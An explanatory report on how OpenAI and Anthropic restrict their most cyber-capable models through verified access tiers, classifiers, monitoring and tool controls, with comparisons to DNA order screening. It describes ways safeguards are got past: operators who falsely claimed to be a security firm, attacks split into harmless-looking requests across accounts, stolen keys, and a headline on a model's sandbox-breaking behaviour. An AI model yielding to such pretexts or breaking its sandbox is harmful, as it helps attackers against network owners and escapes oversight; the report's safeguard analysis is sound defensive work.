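In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its risk framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level lower. OpenAI released the new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September and restricted its most powerful cyber functions. The broadly available version can do defensive tasks but refuses advanced offensive requests, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) and OpenAI's release material.

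On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber and gave it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, every organisation in the Red tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but must meet a further requirement to use GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on CyberScoop and TechCrunch, reports stricter identity and account checks and more monitoring for rule-breaking. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

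OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. An attacker without special access would therefore be unable to use the stronger model, and Astra would also refuse some of their requests.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Training seems better suited to teaching a model to follow a stated scope than to teaching it to guess whether a stranger has permission, because the model can compare each action with a list of permitted systems once that list is in its context. Someone other than the model still has to verify that the list is genuine.

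### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is broadly available, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and requires approval for direct use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the versions released in November. In Fable 5.2, classifiers block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, and most biology research. An earlier model answers blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

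When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for defenders of critical software, it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of these cyber capabilities, and it believed no other company had either. The difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable avoids part of this difficulty by blocking a whole class of work and sending honest professionals to a separate programme.

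In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is just as robust. This would be a clear improvement if most of the removed blocks had affected honest users, but the percentages don't show whether they did, because Anthropic's classifiers can't identify which requests were sent with good intentions.

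### Anthropic's verification route

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers. The table uses the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as they stood in early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming weaknesses | Identity or business verification, description of the work |
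| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of professional testing, staff background checks, control of devices |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Review with the US government, proof of authority to test such systems |

Organisations confirm their own compliance with the security requirements, but Anthropic asks for outside evidence of their work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a weakness. A small firm that has neither must provide a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent document from its work, such as a client reference. Companies that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority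 over those systems approves each test beforehand.

GTG-1002's operators only had to tell Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. To get Red Team Access with the same story, they would have had to build a convincing company or take over a real one. A well-funded group could do this, but it would take far more preparation than writing a sentence in a prompt and would leave evidence for investigators.

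Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic requires most members to let it store their data, and people can review what its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from storage for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it finds activity that violates its policies. Using the programme to serve customers without approval is also grounds for removal. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which is fair to a researcher who forgot a document but also gives a fraudster another chance.

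Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34.

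That is 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. On these tasks, almost all the protection in the Red Team tier came from choosing the right members and monitoring what they did. For ordinary users, the safeguards evidently recognised every operation from its first prompt. Attackers who split up the work try to avoid sending a recognisable prompt, so this result may not apply to them.

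### What a check adds to a conversation

A **linked identity** lets Anthropic connect requests that would otherwise look unrelated. For example, if a verified testing firm asks for pieces of one attack in ten conversations, Anthropic can put them together. This addresses the problem of separate accounts that Sun and colleagues analysed, but only within the programme. It doesn't help when ten ordinary accounts ask for pieces that Fable will answer.

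Verification also makes a new account much harder to get than a text-message check does. Red Team Access requires weeks of review and a company with qualified staff, so an attacker who wanted five unrelated approved accounts would need five such companies. Defense Access is easier to get, since an individual can qualify with an ID and a paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

When users state the scope of their work in an application, the company can compare it with what they later do. Suppose a hospital applies to test its own network, and its account then begins scanning a bank. Each scan may look routine, but the bank is outside the stated scope. This works only if someone keeps the scope up to date and checks the targets against it. It is also much easier to do for a hospital than for a consultancy with new clients every week.

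Controls on an agent's tools can prevent a harmful action rather than detect it afterwards. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to define which systems an agent may contact and to run it in an isolated environment. It also offers a review mode that checks certain actions before the agent carries them out. But customers set many of these limits themselves, so the limits protect well against an agent that oversteps its task but much less well against a customer who wants to misuse it.

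An AI company has more control when it runs the tools itself. In November, OpenAI introduced a testing service, also called Red Team, in which agents look for weaknesses in web applications. The agents work in isolated environments, and a review system controls which applications they can reach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). The service can therefore block agents from reaching an application even if every instruction sounds reasonable, but it still needs a reliable way to determine who owns the application.

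### Giving people results without the model

Some defenders need a list of weaknesses in their code but don't need to query the model themselves. In August, Anthropic began offering such lists through Claude Security, a service for business customers. Mythos scans a customer's code in the background, and the customer receives descriptions of the weaknesses and suggested repairs. A person has to approve each repair. Customers can use the service without joining the verification programme.

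Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when people can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only fixed outputs. Restricting users in this way is a good defence against gradual persuasion of the model. It also removes many opportunities to split a task into harmless-looking parts, because users can't choose the questions.

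A scan result that describes a weakness in widely used software helps the people who maintain the software, but it could also help someone who plans to exploit the weakness with another model. Anthropic limits the scans to code that customers own, so the protection depends partly on how well the company can confirm ownership.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security companies, which use its restricted models in supervised work for clients. Anthropic also lets approved firms use Claude on a client's behalf if their staff review the results and the client never prompts the model or receives its raw output. In both cases, the final user gets the model's help through a firm that has a contract and a reputation to protect.

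None of these controls helps much if an attacker can assemble the whole attack from ordinary answers. Anthropic's public models still review code, fix known problems and look for weaknesses in a user's own software. But if an attack also needs one piece that Fable blocks, such as a working exploit, blocking it can stop the attack even if the attacker has collected everything else. Trusted access works best when few people need that piece and most of them can prove why they need it.

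### Checking orders for DNA

Some controls apply when an attacker needs something that a chatbot can't provide, such as custom-made DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. If an order causes concern, they can ask what it is for or refuse to fill it. These checks apply whether the customer got advice from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

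The people who design this screening face the same problem as AI companies. A customer can split an order between suppliers so that each supplier sees only part of it. Suppliers can check shorter sequences, but these are more likely to resemble harmless ones, so checking them causes more false alarms.

Much of the screening has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers. In 2024, the White House issued a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace the framework. The British government published guidance without legal force in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

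Suppliers can also share screening tools. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, lets them compare encrypted versions of their orders with a common database. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers free screening software. These tools help small suppliers meet the same standard as large ones, so customers gain less by looking for a careless supplier.

Even if suppliers use the same database, they cannot connect orders placed with different companies unless they share some record of what each customer bought. But customers often regard their designs as trade secrets. AI companies would face a similar conflict if they tried to combine their records of users' conversations.

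Still, a DNA supplier has some advantages over a chatbot. It can take time to investigate before it ships anything, and it needs a delivery address. A hacker needs no comparable supplier for the final step, running code against someone else's network, so the owner of that network has to provide the last check.

### People who can't pass the checks

Strict checks exclude some honest people along with attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models before OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August. Defenders who can't join an access programme still face these refusals.

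Independent researchers have the most reason to complain about Anthropic's rules, because they can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good their work is. OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both of its tiers, which suggests that excluding them is a choice about risk rather than a requirement of trusted access.

Some organisations may also fail these checks for reasons they can't change. In the October version of its rules, Anthropic lists the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. For the highest tier, it reviews every applicant with the US government, which may make some foreign organisations reluctant to apply.

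Both companies subsidise defenders with few resources. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders including local governments, community banks and non-profit groups (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The subsidies help people who can't afford access, but not people who lack the required evidence. Services such as Claude Security may help some people without that evidence, because a small company can get its code checked without employing certified testers.

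Privacy is a separate objection. To apply to Anthropic, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Most members must also agree to data storage. A researcher who investigates powerful companies or governments may reasonably worry about a record that links their name to unfinished work.

The companies can reply that ordinary users don't have to join and that stronger capabilities justify closer supervision. This is a good reason to keep records of exploit writing, but not to demand identification from everyone who asks for help with code. Anthropic's plan to let customers hold their own monitoring data won't help someone who objects to giving their name.

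### Stolen and borrowed accounts

A check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it later, as the case of the OALABS intruder suggests.

Both companies have made their programmes harder to enter with stolen login details. OpenAI has its hardware keys, and Anthropic requires Red Team members to use login methods that resist phishing. Anthropic will require the same of Defense members from 15 December 2026. Until then, they may use API keys only if the keys expire within seven days. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but GTG-1002 needed only hours to extract a database, so a few days could be enough for an attacker.

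Secure logins also can't protect an account if an attacker already controls the owner's computer, or if the owner is willing to help. Anthropic requires Red Team members to check their staff's backgrounds and control the devices those staff use. It limits the number of users, so investigators have fewer people to consider after an incident. These measures make it harder to borrow an account, but a dishonest employee could still pass all the checks. The company therefore has to keep monitoring accounts after approving them, since attackers have good reason to want an account it trusts.

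### When attackers can use open-weight models

A company's restrictions on its own model do not affect people who run an open-weight model instead. Some attackers have already switched models after one refused. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, open-weight models would match the best closed models of September 2026 on these tasks sometime between January and April 2027.

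TechCrunch reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, told SecurityBrief US, "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". Both complaints are strongest where an open model can already do the work, because refusing a defender achieves little when the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

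The argument is weaker for capabilities that only closed models have. A delay of several months gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can search for them equally well. Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified weaknesses. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Partners or Anthropic rated more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high severity.

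These figures come from a survey of some of the partners, who did not all classify their findings in the same way. Users also remain exposed after a weakness is found until someone writes a fix and they install it. If open-weight models catch up before then, the delay will have protected users less than one would expect from the figures.

The restrictions should therefore change as open models improve. A company has little reason to keep blocking a routine task that anyone can do with a downloaded model. It has more reason to apply strict checks to its newest and strongest model, and to review those checks every few months.

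### No public evidence of less misuse

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that its programme has reduced misuse. Their tests measure how often a model refuses or a filter blocks a request, but don't track whether attackers gave up, got in with a false identity or used another model.

The evidence that the programmes help defenders is better. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency found four weaknesses in software that EU institutions use, and that repairs are available for all four. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six weaknesses in network equipment, and the manufacturer's repairs stopped attacks that the team had already observed. Better access for defenders prevented harm in that case, but the case doesn't show that restricting access kept the models from attackers.

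To measure that effect, the companies could report how many applications they reject for suspected fraud, how many approved accounts they later close for misuse, and how many known attacks involved an approved account. But a low number of attacks through approved accounts would be hard to interpret without knowing how many attackers had moved to open-weight models.
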